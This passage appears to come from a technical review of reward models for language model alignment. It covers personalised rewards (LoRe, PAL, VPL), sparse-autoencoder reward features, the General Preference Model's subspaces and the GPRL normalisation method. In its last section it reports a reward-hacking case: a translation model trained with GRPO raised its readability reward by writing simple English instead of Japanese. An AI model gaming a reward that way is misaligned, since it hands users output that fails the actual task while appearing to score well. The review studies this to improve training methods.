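Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single shared reward and two earlier personalised methods. PAL places each person at an ideal point and scores responses by how close they are to it, while VPL uses an encoder to turn a person's past choices into a code for the reward model. The table gives accuracy in percent on people who were not in the training data:

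| Dataset | Examples per new person | Single reward | PAL | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The PersonalLLM users are simulated, and their rewards are mixtures of ten reward models' scores with weights that add up to 1, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. The other two datasets have real people, though only 20 of them supplied the training data for the Reddit row. On PRISM, which has 643 people in each group, a gain of 10 points from about four examples is large. None of the alternatives gives everyone the same mixture of LoRe's shared rewards, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from the personal weights.

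A later comparison, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), was less favourable. It ran LoRe, PAL, VPL and a method by Shenfeld and colleagues on the same frozen hidden states, and VPL was the strongest. But a ranker trained without any labels from individual users matched VPL within noise on all three datasets. In that test, the language model already had the user's profile when it wrote the candidate responses, which left less for a personalised reward to add.

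Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested more directly whether it helps to know who made each choice. They defined 13 features that a program can compute, such as length and the number of adverbs, and simulated people who each like or dislike every feature. The model learned 32 features of its own from these people's choices. Given 10 choices from each of 500 new people, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model without identifying who made each choice, then refitted its last layer to each new person. The refitted model did no better than the unadjusted one.

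That result seems to conflict with the gains from PCA, which also starts from a model that never distinguished between people. But Barreto and colleagues refitted the whole last layer to 10 examples, without first reducing it to 50 directions. Their simulated people could also have opposite tastes, which partly cancel when a model learns from everyone's choices together. When they used existing reward models in place of people, their model's advantage was less consistent, but it still matched or beat both alternatives in most cases.

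Barreto and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. With m people and n choices per person, the limit depends mainly on

(variance within people / n + variance between people) / m

More choices per person reduce only the first term. If both variances equal 1, the two terms add up to 0.101 with 100 choices from each of 10 people, and to 0.002 with one choice from each of 1,000 people. Collecting choices from many people is therefore better for reducing this total, but estimating any one person's weights still takes several choices from that person.

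### Asking better questions and allowing for uncertainty

Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the number of choices a person has to make by selecting the questions. After each answer, they ask about the pair of responses for which the person's preference is most uncertain given what they know so far. They report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to estimate the weights. In a test with real people, responses aligned to the individual beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time.

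A person's weights are also hard to estimate from only a few choices. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that LoRe and the method of Shenfeld and colleagues give a single estimate of each person's weights, however few choices the person has made. Their method represents each person as a probability distribution, which narrows as the person makes more choices. It gives more weight to the shared rewards whose distributions are closest to the person's.

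The method also trains less strongly on pairs about which the shared rewards disagree. If two equally weighted rewards put the chosen response ahead by 3 and behind by 1, the average margin is 1 and the variance is 4. The loss divides the margin by

√(1 + π · 4 / 8) ≈ 1.60

which lowers the predicted probability from 73% to 65%. Another term in the loss pushes the shared rewards' distributions apart, so differences between people are no longer the only thing that determines the split. Lee, Kweon and colleagues report higher accuracy than all the earlier methods on the same three datasets that Bose and colleagues used.

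### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that list:

f = TopK(W_enc (h − b))

ĥ = W_dec f + b

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

TopK keeps the K largest features and sets the rest to zero. Because of this limit, some feature directions reconstruct the hidden states better than others. Suppose K is 1 and the hidden states are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Features along the two axes reconstruct both perfectly. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, the best reconstruction of (2, 0) is (1, 1), with a squared error of 2. PCA would mix the two axis features, because its first component would be (0.71, −0.71), the direction in which the two states differ.

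Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model on such features. They trained the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text and only the last token of each sentence, to capture the meaning of whole sentences rather than single words. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features and keeps 192 of them active. They then removed the later layers and added one weight per feature:

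r = w₁ f₁ + w₂ f₂ + …

They froze the encoder and trained these weights and the remaining layers on the Skywork-Reward data with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The preference choices therefore determine how much each feature counts, while sparsity on general text determines the features themselves. This separation is incomplete because training changes the layers that feed the encoder, and the loss does not require a feature to keep its original meaning.

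The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. It scored 68.4 with a randomly initialised layer of the same size in place of the encoder, and 71.5 with an autoencoder trained on all tokens. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 71.8, so the sparse features did not reduce accuracy here, even though the model has only about half the layers. A version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had already scored higher than 73.6, so the score is the best only among the models Zhang, Shi and colleagues chose to compare, though they call it the best of all.

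To find out what the features respond to, they collected texts that activate each one and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and one with a negative weight responds to harmful advice. Some descriptions fit their texts only loosely. For example, the texts for a feature called "Ethical considerations" include a stock closing line that invites further questions, and those for "Derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and use aliases.

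Since the reward is a weighted sum, a developer can change one feature's weight without retraining. Zhang, Shi and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other rewards barely changed. Those other rewards covered both the rejected responses to safety prompts and every response to other prompts, so rewards for unsafe answers could have risen without noticeably changing the overall distribution.

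Researchers can also apply a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model. *SAFER* (2025) applies one to a trained reward model's hidden states on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and looks for features associated with safety. It then uses these features to select which preference pairs to corrupt or remove, to test whether the features matter for what a reward model learns.

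## What does each subspace represent, and how many are there?

The General Preference Model learns from records of which response a judge preferred. The records don't include the judge's reasons, so any name for a subspace has to come from outside the data. Zhang and colleagues write that each pair of coordinates can capture a distinct aspect of preference, such as helpfulness, correctness or style, and call this "automatic subspace discovery". Umer and colleagues name the three subspaces of their model: helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

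Neither group reports testing these names. Umer and colleagues give theirs in a footnote, and none of their experiments examines what a subspace responds to. Zhang and colleagues' appendices contain proofs, benchmark results and sample responses. Their only picture of learned embeddings shows how the model arranges cycles of three, four and five responses, and it doesn't relate any coordinate to an attribute.

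The names matter because Umer and colleagues use them to explain their results. They write that their training method can reduce the weight of the verbosity axis if the policy drifts toward verbosity. That explanation holds only if the axis tracks verbosity and little else.

### What "helpfulness against verbosity" could mean

Suppose that coordinate 1 of a subspace measures verbosity and coordinate 2 measures helpfulness. The subspace score for response A over response B is A₂B₁ − A₁B₂. If all four numbers are positive, A wins when A₂/A₁ is larger than B₂/B₁, meaning that A has more helpfulness per unit of verbosity. For example, a response with helpfulness 0.6 and verbosity 0.3 beats one with helpfulness 0.8 and verbosity 0.5, by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.06.

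Preference data cannot confirm that the coordinates have these meanings, because rotating the plane by 45 degrees would turn each coordinate into a mixture of helpfulness and verbosity without changing any score. A name can therefore describe only what changes as a response moves around the circle. The direction of movement is still meaningful, because subspace weights are never negative and being slightly ahead always counts in a response's favour.

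### Derivation: the number of subspaces need not match the number of attributes

Neither group gives this derivation or the next one, but both follow from the formulas for the score. Suppose that a judge compares two responses on n attributes, a₁ to aₙ, and adds up the differences with fixed weights:

s(A, B) = w₁ (a₁(A) − a₁(B)) + … + wₙ (aₙ(A) − aₙ(B))

Collecting the terms for each response gives

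s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B), where r = w₁ a₁ + … + wₙ aₙ

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and a single subspace can reproduce it, however many attributes there are, if the embeddings can have any length. If a judge averages the four UltraFeedback ratings, a response rated 5, 5, 3 and 3 ties with one rated 4 on everything, and we can't tell from the judge's choice how the two differ.

Weights that depend on the prompt do not change this result, because judges compare responses to the same prompt. ArmoRM, which ranked most of the pairs in the original Skywork-Reward data, uses such weights. Most of the data behind Umer and colleagues' three subspaces therefore came from a judge whose preferences on any one prompt would fit in a single subspace.

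A single attribute can also require two subspaces. Imagine a judge who cares only about accuracy, barely notices small gaps and is nearly certain about large ones, so that the score is the cube of the gap. For accuracies a and b,

(a − b)³ = (a³ − b³) + 3 (ab² − a²b)

The first bracket is the score of a subspace with coordinates (1, a³), and the second is that of a subspace with coordinates (a², a). No single subspace can reproduce all the scores for four answers with accuracies 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the second subspace, the less accurate answer wins whenever both accuracies are positive. Someone who studied only that subspace might call it "fluency against accuracy", although fluency doesn't affect the judge's scores.

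If embeddings can have any length, the number of subspaces needed for a set of responses is half the rank of their table of pairwise scores. The rank counts independent patterns in the comparisons, which need not correspond to qualities that people can name. A table of n responses never needs more than n/2 subspaces, so one subspace is enough for any single pair. With unit-length embeddings, an extra subspace may represent nothing and only bring the length up to 1.

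### Derivation: with equal weights, many splits fit equally well

Zhang and colleagues show that the score can be written with one complex number z_l per subspace. If every weight is 1,

s(A, B) = Im(z₁(A) z̄₁(B) + … + zₖ(A) z̄ₖ(B))

The sum in brackets is the complex version of a dot product. A unitary matrix U is the complex version of a rotation, and it satisfies U\*U = I, where U\* is the transpose of U with the sign of every imaginary part reversed. Multiplying every response's list of complex coordinates by the same U leaves all these products unchanged:

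z(B)\* U\* U z(A) = z(B)\* z(A)

It also preserves the length of every embedding. The mixed embeddings therefore predict the same probability as the original embeddings for every pair, and have the same training loss.

Take the earlier example, in which A = (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) and B = (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), and mix the two complex coordinates with

U = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

| | Subspace 1 | Subspace 2 | Sum |
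|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.8i | 0.6 | |
| B, original | 0.8 | 0.6i | |
| Subspace score, original | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| A, mixed | 0.42 + 0.57i | −0.42 + 0.57i | |
| B, mixed | 0.57 + 0.42i | 0.57 − 0.42i | |
| Subspace score, mixed | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

In the original embeddings, A scores higher in one subspace and B in the other, which looks like a trade-off between two qualities. In the mixed embeddings, A scores slightly higher in both. Other unitary matrices can give subspace 1 any score from −0.36 to 0.64 for this pair, and the two subspace scores still add up to 0.28.

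With k subspaces, k² − k numbers specify how a mixture changes the split, so three subspaces need six. (Another k numbers describe rotations within each plane, which don't affect the subspace scores.) Without the unit-length rule, there are even more possibilities. For example, stretching one coordinate of a plane and shrinking the other by the same factor preserves every area.

The training objective does not favour one mixture over another. Mixing the embedding head's matrix W leaves its predictions and norm unchanged, so a penalty on large parameters would not distinguish the versions either. The random starting values largely determine which version training produces. The optimizer may also make some mixtures more likely, because common optimizers scale each parameter's step separately, but this effect is unrelated to accuracy or safety.

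### What unequal weights change

Unequal weights make the split matter. The table shows the probability that A beats B in the same example, with weights that add up to 1 and the usual temperature of 0.1:

| Weights on subspaces 1 and 2 | Original embeddings | Mixed embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 71% | 80% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 17% | 80% |

If judges usually preferred B on prompts with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, training would favour the original embeddings over the mixed ones. In general, a mixture leaves every preference on a prompt unchanged only if

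U Λ = Λ U

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of that prompt's weights. If all the weights differ, only rotations within each plane satisfy this condition. If two weights are equal, those two subspaces can still mix freely.

This restriction depends on the unit-length rule. Without that rule, the model could multiply each coordinate by the square root of its weight, set all the weights to 1, and mix the subspaces as before. The restriction applies only within a single prompt, because the embeddings depend on the prompt. A flexible enough model could use one split for history questions and another for poems.

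Even if the data fully determines the split, the subspaces may not match attributes that people can name. Unequal weights show which parts of a comparison gain or lose importance together as the prompt changes. If accuracy and brevity always mattered more on the same prompts, one subspace could represent both.

The available results suggest that judges' choices provide little information about the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the gate that sets the weights brought only a modest gain when the embeddings had unit length. Huang and colleagues replaced the gate with a single learned number in their hybrid model, which combines an ordinary reward with subspaces. With two subspaces, the RewardBench 2 average fell from 57.12 to 56.76 for the smaller base model and rose from 70.67 to 71.04 for the larger. If equal weights predict choices about as well as unequal ones, those choices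 give little reason to prefer one split to another.

### Which weights did Umer and colleagues use?

Umer and colleagues describe weights that depend on the prompt, both in the formula for comparing two responses and in the step that combines the subspaces during policy training. But their table of settings for the main results lists a weight of 1 for every subspace and the prompt head, which would compute the weights, as disabled.

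They may have trained the General Preference Model with equal weights. In that case the second derivation applies in full, and the data could not have favoured their three axes over any unitary mixture of them. Or they may have trained the preference model with the gate and switched it off when they trained the policy. The data could then have partly determined the split, but policy training would not have used the weights that determined it.

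Umer and colleagues rescale the scores of each subspace separately before adding them, so two preference models with different splits can train the policy differently even if they agree on every comparison.

### Supplying the attributes in advance

The problem is easier if the separate scores are already known. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, study a judge who applies a weighted sum to a vector of d scores and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. They prove that if the differences between the compared vectors span all d dimensions, the judge's weights can be estimated from a number of comparisons proportional to

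d · log(1/δ) / ε²

where ε sets the size of the error and δ is the probability of exceeding it. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons.

Cherukuri and Lala present their framework as a way to infer the vector of rewards, but this theorem recovers only the weights, because the estimator takes the vectors as inputs. If the vectors were also unknown, one could mix them and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any choice. The same is true of rewards shared between people. The theorem suits attribute heads, which have labels, better than it suits the General Preference Model.

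*BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting biases in reward models, learns sparse features from the difference between two responses' hidden states. Sparsity alone does not determine which feature represents which attribute, so the method reserves one feature each for length, sycophancy, confidence and other attributes chosen beforehand. It trains each reserved feature on natural differences in its attribute and on rewrites that deliberately change that attribute.

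### Testing a name by changing one attribute

Researchers could test whether existing subspaces are named accurately by editing one attribute of a response and measuring which subspace scores change. Two recent methods do something similar for ordinary reward models.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations of why a reward model scores one response higher than another, for instance that it rewards concrete examples. The method adds the behaviour named in the explanation to the lower-scoring response, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and rescores both with the same reward model. The evidence is strongest when adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

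*DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response to neutralise surface properties such as formatting, verbosity and tone while keeping its content. It then measures how much the response's lead over the rejected one changes and whether the preference reverses. When no valid rewrite exists, the method records a sensitivity of zero, so a zero can mean either that the preference is stable or that it was not tested.

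The same edits could test the subspaces of the General Preference Model. If Umer and colleagues named them correctly, padding an answer should mainly affect the first subspace, and changing "1989" to "1991" in an answer about the Berlin Wall should mainly affect the second.

Two features of the model complicate the measurement:

- An edit may change a response's distance from the origin of a subspace but not its angle. The subspace score between the edited and original versions is then zero, even though the edit affects comparisons with other responses. Researchers should therefore compare both versions with a fixed set of other responses.
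- The unit-length rule links the subspaces. In a model with two subspaces, an edit that moves a response from a distance of 0.8 to 0.9 in one of them reduces its distance in the other from 0.60 to 0.44. Scores in the second subspace can shrink even if the edit did not touch the attribute it represents.

The edits are also imperfect. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats a perfect one-attribute edit of a text as intractable and uses language models to approximate one. For example, adding a missing fact usually makes an answer longer, and a language model may impose its own style on everything it rewrites. *BiasReducer* uses a separate term in its loss to absorb changes that all the rewrites share. A simpler control would be to have the language model paraphrase each response without changing the attribute, and to subtract the effect of paraphrasing.

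### Testing a name by correlation with ratings

Testing for correlation with ratings would take less work. The rated responses in UltraFeedback form 383,802 pairs, and researchers could compare each pair's subspace score with the differences in the four ratings. Since these ratings tend to rise and fall together, the most informative pairs would be those that differ on only one rating.

Studies of other reward models show that such correlations need careful interpretation. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examines a reward model trained on 400,000 preference pairs and measures how close each response lies to the centre of a cluster for each named preference. Responses near the harmlessness centre typically contained more harmful language, so closeness seems to reflect whether harm is relevant to a response rather than whether the response is harmless. Some responses were far from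 every centre, which suggests that the model used something the named preferences don't cover.

One component can also contribute to several attributes. Luo and colleagues split a reward model by principal component analysis and calculated how much weight each component should have for different kinds of preference. The weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and linguistic creativity, while many other pairs of attributes had correlations below 0.1. A component that predicts humour may therefore predict storytelling just as well.

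A correlation can also disappear when the attribute conflicts with the features that usually accompany it. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested whether general text embeddings, which represent a text as a vector, place statements close together when the same person would endorse both. On 11 datasets from online deliberations, four standard embedding models placed a participant's preferred statement closer to the participant's own statement 58 to 65% of the time.

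Blair and colleagues then used GPT-4o to write 875 harder cases. In each, one statement shared the participant's opinion but used different words, and the other used similar words for the opposite opinion. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Embedding model | Natural statements | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 |
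| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 8.2 |

In one case, changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reversed the statement's meaning, but the reversed statement was still more similar to the original (0.87) than a paraphrase that kept the meaning (0.82). Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference signal came almost entirely from wording, which usually correlates with opinion.

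The same could happen with a subspace called "accuracy". If accurate answers in the preference data are usually detailed, a subspace that tracks detail will correlate with accuracy ratings. Comparing fluent wrong answers with clumsy right ones would be a stronger test, and would directly check whether the name "factual accuracy against fluency" fits a subspace.

### Testing a name by repeating the training

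If the data determines the subspaces, retraining the model from different random starting values should produce the same ones, perhaps in a different order. Researchers could score the same pairs with both versions and correlate the scores from each subspace of one with those from each subspace of the other. With three subspaces, a stable split would give a three-by-three table with one large correlation in each row and column. If the total scores agreed but the individual subspaces matched only after a unitary transformation mixed them, the subspaces' names would describe one training run rather than the preference data.

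Two runs could also agree because they started from the same language model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) finds that reward models are more alike when they share a base model or developer or are similar in size, and concludes that they appear to inherit biases from their base models. Agreement between runs that started from different base models would therefore be better evidence that a subspace reflects the judges' preferences. Umer and colleagues trained models on both Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same preference data, but they do not report whether the resulting subspaces agree.

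None of the studies that edited responses, examined ratings or compared models tested the subspaces of a General Preference Model. The names remain hypotheses.

### Accuracy by number of subspaces

Zhang and colleagues trained models with one to four subspaces. These are their RewardBench scores, with both the gate and unit length:

| Base model | Subspaces | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
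|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | none (Bradley–Terry) | 67.32 | 63.37 | 85.68 | 83.04 | 74.85 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 1 | 77.37 | 73.46 | 85.00 | 85.50 | 80.33 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 2 | 78.77 | 72.59 | 85.54 | 84.82 | 80.43 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 3 | 79.61 | 75.66 | 85.27 | 88.61 | 82.29 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 4 | 78.49 | 74.34 | 84.19 | 86.95 | 81.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none (Bradley–Terry) | 88.55 | 85.75 | 91.49 | 96.47 | 90.56 |
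| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 91.62 | 88.38 | 90.68 | 94.82 | 91.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 93.30 | 86.18 | 91.22 | 95.69 | 91.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 91.90 | 87.50 | 91.62 | 96.40 | 91.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | 93.58 | 87.50 | 91.08 | 95.44 | 91.90 |

The smaller model does best with three subspaces (six coordinates) and the larger with four (eight coordinates). For the larger model, however, the averages for one to four subspaces differ by only 0.53 points, less than the gap of up to 0.8 points between one-subspace models that should have been equivalent.

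The best number of subspaces also depends on other design choices. Without the gate, the larger model does best with two subspaces, whether or not the embeddings have unit length. With the gate but without unit-length embeddings, the smaller model does best with four. When Huang and colleagues retrained the model and tested it on RewardBench 2, adding a second subspace raised the smaller model's score by 1.08 points and lowered the larger model's by 0.39.

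Most of the improvement over Bradley–Terry comes with the first subspace, which adds 5.48 of the 7.44 points for the smaller model and 0.81 of the 1.34 points for the larger. A single subspace cannot separate several attributes, so that part of the gain must have another explanation. There is no sign of a specialised subspace in the safety scores either. Going from two subspaces to three changes them by −0.27 and +0.40 points, and the smaller Bradley–Terry model scores higher on safety than any of the smaller models with subspaces in the table.

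### Win rate by number of subspaces

The number of subspaces matters much more when Umer and colleagues use the scores to train a policy. They report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Subspaces | 2-billion-parameter preference model | 8-billion-parameter preference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.92 | 44.21 |
| 2 | 47.30 | 51.86 |
| 3 | 51.08 | 56.51 |
| 4 | 50.62 | 56.18 |
| 6 | 49.81 | 55.74 |

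In Umer and colleagues' results, going from one subspace to two produces a larger gain than going from two to three. The gains are 7.65 and 4.65 points for the larger preference model, and 7.38 and 3.78 points for the smaller one. Their appendix, however, calls the step from two to three the largest.

The decline after three subspaces is small. A win rate on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to about 1.8 percentage points, and Umer and colleagues report one result per setting. The order is the same for both preference models, which makes a slight decline somewhat more plausible, but the results are consistent with no decline.

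Umer and colleagues attribute the plateau to the Skywork-Reward data, which they believe reflects only a few facets of quality. They think further subspaces pick up noise that their training method then amplifies. They acknowledge that they used only one preference dataset, so they could not check whether a dataset with more facets would move the plateau.

The accuracy results make this explanation less convincing. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork-Reward data, and going from one subspace to three raised its RewardBench average by only 0.49 points. In Umer and colleagues' experiments, the win rate rose by 12.3 points over the same range. The extra subspaces seem to help mainly by changing how the training method uses the scores, and less by capturing judgements that one subspace misses.

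To test whether the particular split matters, researchers could take one trained preference model with equal weights, mix its subspaces with several random unitary matrices, and train a policy on each version. All the versions would make identical predictions about every pair, so any consistent difference in win rate would come from the split. If the win rates were the same, the benefit would not depend on having separate subspaces for accuracy, safety or any other attribute.

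## How does a vector of scores train a language model?

General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), the method of Umer and colleagues, puts the subspace scores on a common scale and then adds them to get the single number that training requires. It otherwise follows group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 for training on mathematics. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict what score to expect on each prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expectation. The advantage of response i is

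A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four responses have rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first response more likely, makes the last less likely and leaves the other two alone. In full, the algorithm maximises the average of

min(q(i) · A(i), clip(q(i)) · A(i)) − β · KL

Here q(i) is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The clip function keeps q(i) close to 1, which removes the incentive to change a response's probability a lot in one step. KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, and β sets the penalty for moving. Umer and colleagues update the policy once per group, when q(i) is still 1, so clipping should have no effect in their experiments.

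### From eight responses to one advantage

GPRL changes only how the advantage is calculated:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, each up to 512 tokens long.
2. The General Preference Model, whose parameters stay fixed, embeds each response. In each subspace l, the algorithm computes the subspace score for all 28 pairs.
3. It averages each response's scores against the other seven, which gives ŝ_l(i).
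4. It normalises these averages within the subspace: A_l(i) = (ŝ_l(i) − μ_l) / σ_l, where μ_l and σ_l are their mean and standard deviation. If all eight averages are equal, the advantages are zero.
5. It multiplies each result by the subspace weight and adds them up: A(i) = λ₁ A₁(i) + … + λₖ Aₖ(i).
6. It puts A(i) into the GRPO formula and updates the policy.

The mean μ_l is always zero, because A's score against B cancels B's score against A. Step 4 therefore only divides by the spread.

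Step 3 discards cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, all three averages are zero, so a group of only these three produces no training signal in that subspace. The preference model can represent cycles, but the policy learns only from each response's average.

### An example with four responses

Suppose there are four responses and two subspaces, both with a weight of 1:

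| Response | Average, subspace 1 | Average, subspace 2 | Simple sum | Normalised, subspace 1 | Normalised, subspace 2 | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 1.37 | −0.94 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 1.41 | 1.76 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.34 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| D | −0.40 | −0.02 | −0.42 | −1.37 | −0.94 | −2.31 |

Simply adding the scores gives A the higher sum, because the scores in subspace 2 are so small that they hardly affect the result. Normalisation divides the scores in subspace 1 by their spread of 0.29 and those in subspace 2 by their spread of 0.021. This multiplies them by about 3.4 and 47 respectively, which gives B a clearly higher sum than A.

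If subspace 2 tracks factual accuracy, and errors lower its score consistently but only slightly, then normalisation gives the right result. Without it, an attribute with larger score differences would have outweighed accuracy.

But the same arithmetic applies if the differences in subspace 2 are noise. If errors in the preference model had swapped the subspace 2 averages of A and B, the totals would be 2.79 for A and −0.60 for B. A change of 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, would reverse the result. Dividing all the subspace 2 averages by 100 would not change the totals, because the spread of those averages would shrink by the same factor.

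*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, gives an extreme case for a group of eight responses. If seven have the same reward and one has a slightly higher reward, that one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO with a single reward. Other things being equal, the minimum error in the estimated update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. With separate normalisation, a noisy subspace can also compete with an informative one on the same prompt.

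Because training follows the preference model's separate scores, the policy can also learn to favour a response that the preference model ranks lower overall. Suppose each pairwise score in the example is three-quarters of the difference between the two averages, which reproduces the averages in the table. A then beats B by 0.225 in subspace 1 and loses by 0.0375 in subspace 2. With weights of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the preference model gives A an 87% chance of winning, yet B gets the larger advantage.

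### Results

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes over prompts from UltraFeedback. For comparison, they ran GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same Skywork-Reward data as their preference model.

They also tested Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), General Preference Optimization (GPO), a similar method that Zhang and colleagues designed for their preference model, and DPO with its simpler variant SimPO. These are the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, using the 8-billion-parameter versions of the reward models:

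| Method | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 40.30% | 37.90% | 1,837 |
| SimPO | none | 44.70% | 40.50% | 1,825 |
| SPPO | Bradley–Terry | 42.55% | 40.92% | 1,948 |
| SPPO | General Preference Model | 39.45% | 41.64% | 2,385 |
| GPO | General Preference Model | 38.98% | 41.54% | 3,249 |
| GRPO | Bradley–Terry | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1,893 |
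| GPRL, pooled normalisation | General Preference Model | 52.34% | 47.86% | 2,104 |
| GPRL, separate normalisation | General Preference Model | 56.51% | 48.33% | 1,600 |

(Umer and colleagues give the lengths in tokens, but AlpacaEval normally counts characters.)

GPRL beats GRPO by 14.6 points on the length-controlled win rate and by 7.8 points on the raw one, so much of its lead comes from winning with shorter answers. GPO with a smaller preference model had almost the same raw win rate as GPRL, 48.25%, but its answers had an average length of 2,582. Using the General Preference Model does not by itself shorten answers, since SPPO and GPO produced longer ones with it than with a Bradley–Terry model.

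GPRL also beat GRPO on the other tests, by smaller margins. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, it scored 8.33, against 7.69 for GRPO and 8.12 for the best alternative. On WildBench, which uses real users' requests, it scored 37.98, against 35.41 for GRPO and 37.05 for SimPO. On Arena-Hard v2, it won 1.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 0.8%, a difference of two or three questions out of 500.

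Umer and colleagues also applied GPRL to three other policies. With Gemma-2-9B it reached 74.31% on AlpacaEval 2.0, only 1.9 points more than the published figure for SimPO on that model. They did not report GRPO results for these policies, so it is unclear whether GPRL's large advantage over GRPO extends to them.

The AlpacaEval judge, GPT-4 Turbo, can also be biased about style, as Umer and colleagues note, and length control does not correct for that. The reward models learned from a single preference dataset, so the results do not show how GPRL would perform with different judgements. The GRPO result is somewhat uncertain because the main table gives 41.92% and an appendix gives 43.18%, with no explanation for the difference.

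### How much does separate normalisation contribute?

Pooled normalisation divides the scores from all the subspaces by one shared standard deviation. In the worked example, this would give A 1.84 and B 0.63, the same order as the simple sums. With equal weights, pooled normalisation amounts to training on a single number, the sum of the subspace scores, except when GPRL's drift monitor changes the weights because one subspace has begun to dominate.

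The pooled version still beat GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward by 10.4 points. Separate normalisation added another 4.2 points to the length-controlled win rate but only 0.5 to the raw one, and it cut the average answer length by about a quarter. With the smaller preference model, it added 4.0 points to the length-controlled win rate and 0.4 to the raw one, and cut length by about a fifth. Since the raw win rate barely changed in either case, separate normalisation seems mainly to have made the answers shorter.

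All the GPRL runs in the table use the drift monitor. Without it, the version with separate normalisation scored 52.84%. Umer and colleagues do not report a run that omits both the monitor and separate normalisation, so their results do not show how much the summed subspace scores achieve alone.

Another possible explanation for GPRL's lead over GRPO is that its advantages are larger. GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1. Adding the advantages from three uncorrelated subspaces, each with a standard deviation of 1, gives a total with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7, and Umer and colleagues' formulas do not rescale this total. With the same β, GPRL's penalty for moving away from the reference policy is then weaker relative to the advantages, so the policy may move further. Scaling both methods' advantages to the same size would separate this effect from any benefit of the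 subspaces.

### Other methods that normalise rewards separately

Before GPRL, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) normalised each reward separately to stop GRPO from concentrating on whichever reward varies most. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. Normalising each reward before summing makes both correlations 0.71.

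In one experiment, researchers trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model learned to raise its readability score by writing simple English instead of Japanese. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's output to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when each reward was normalised separately during training.

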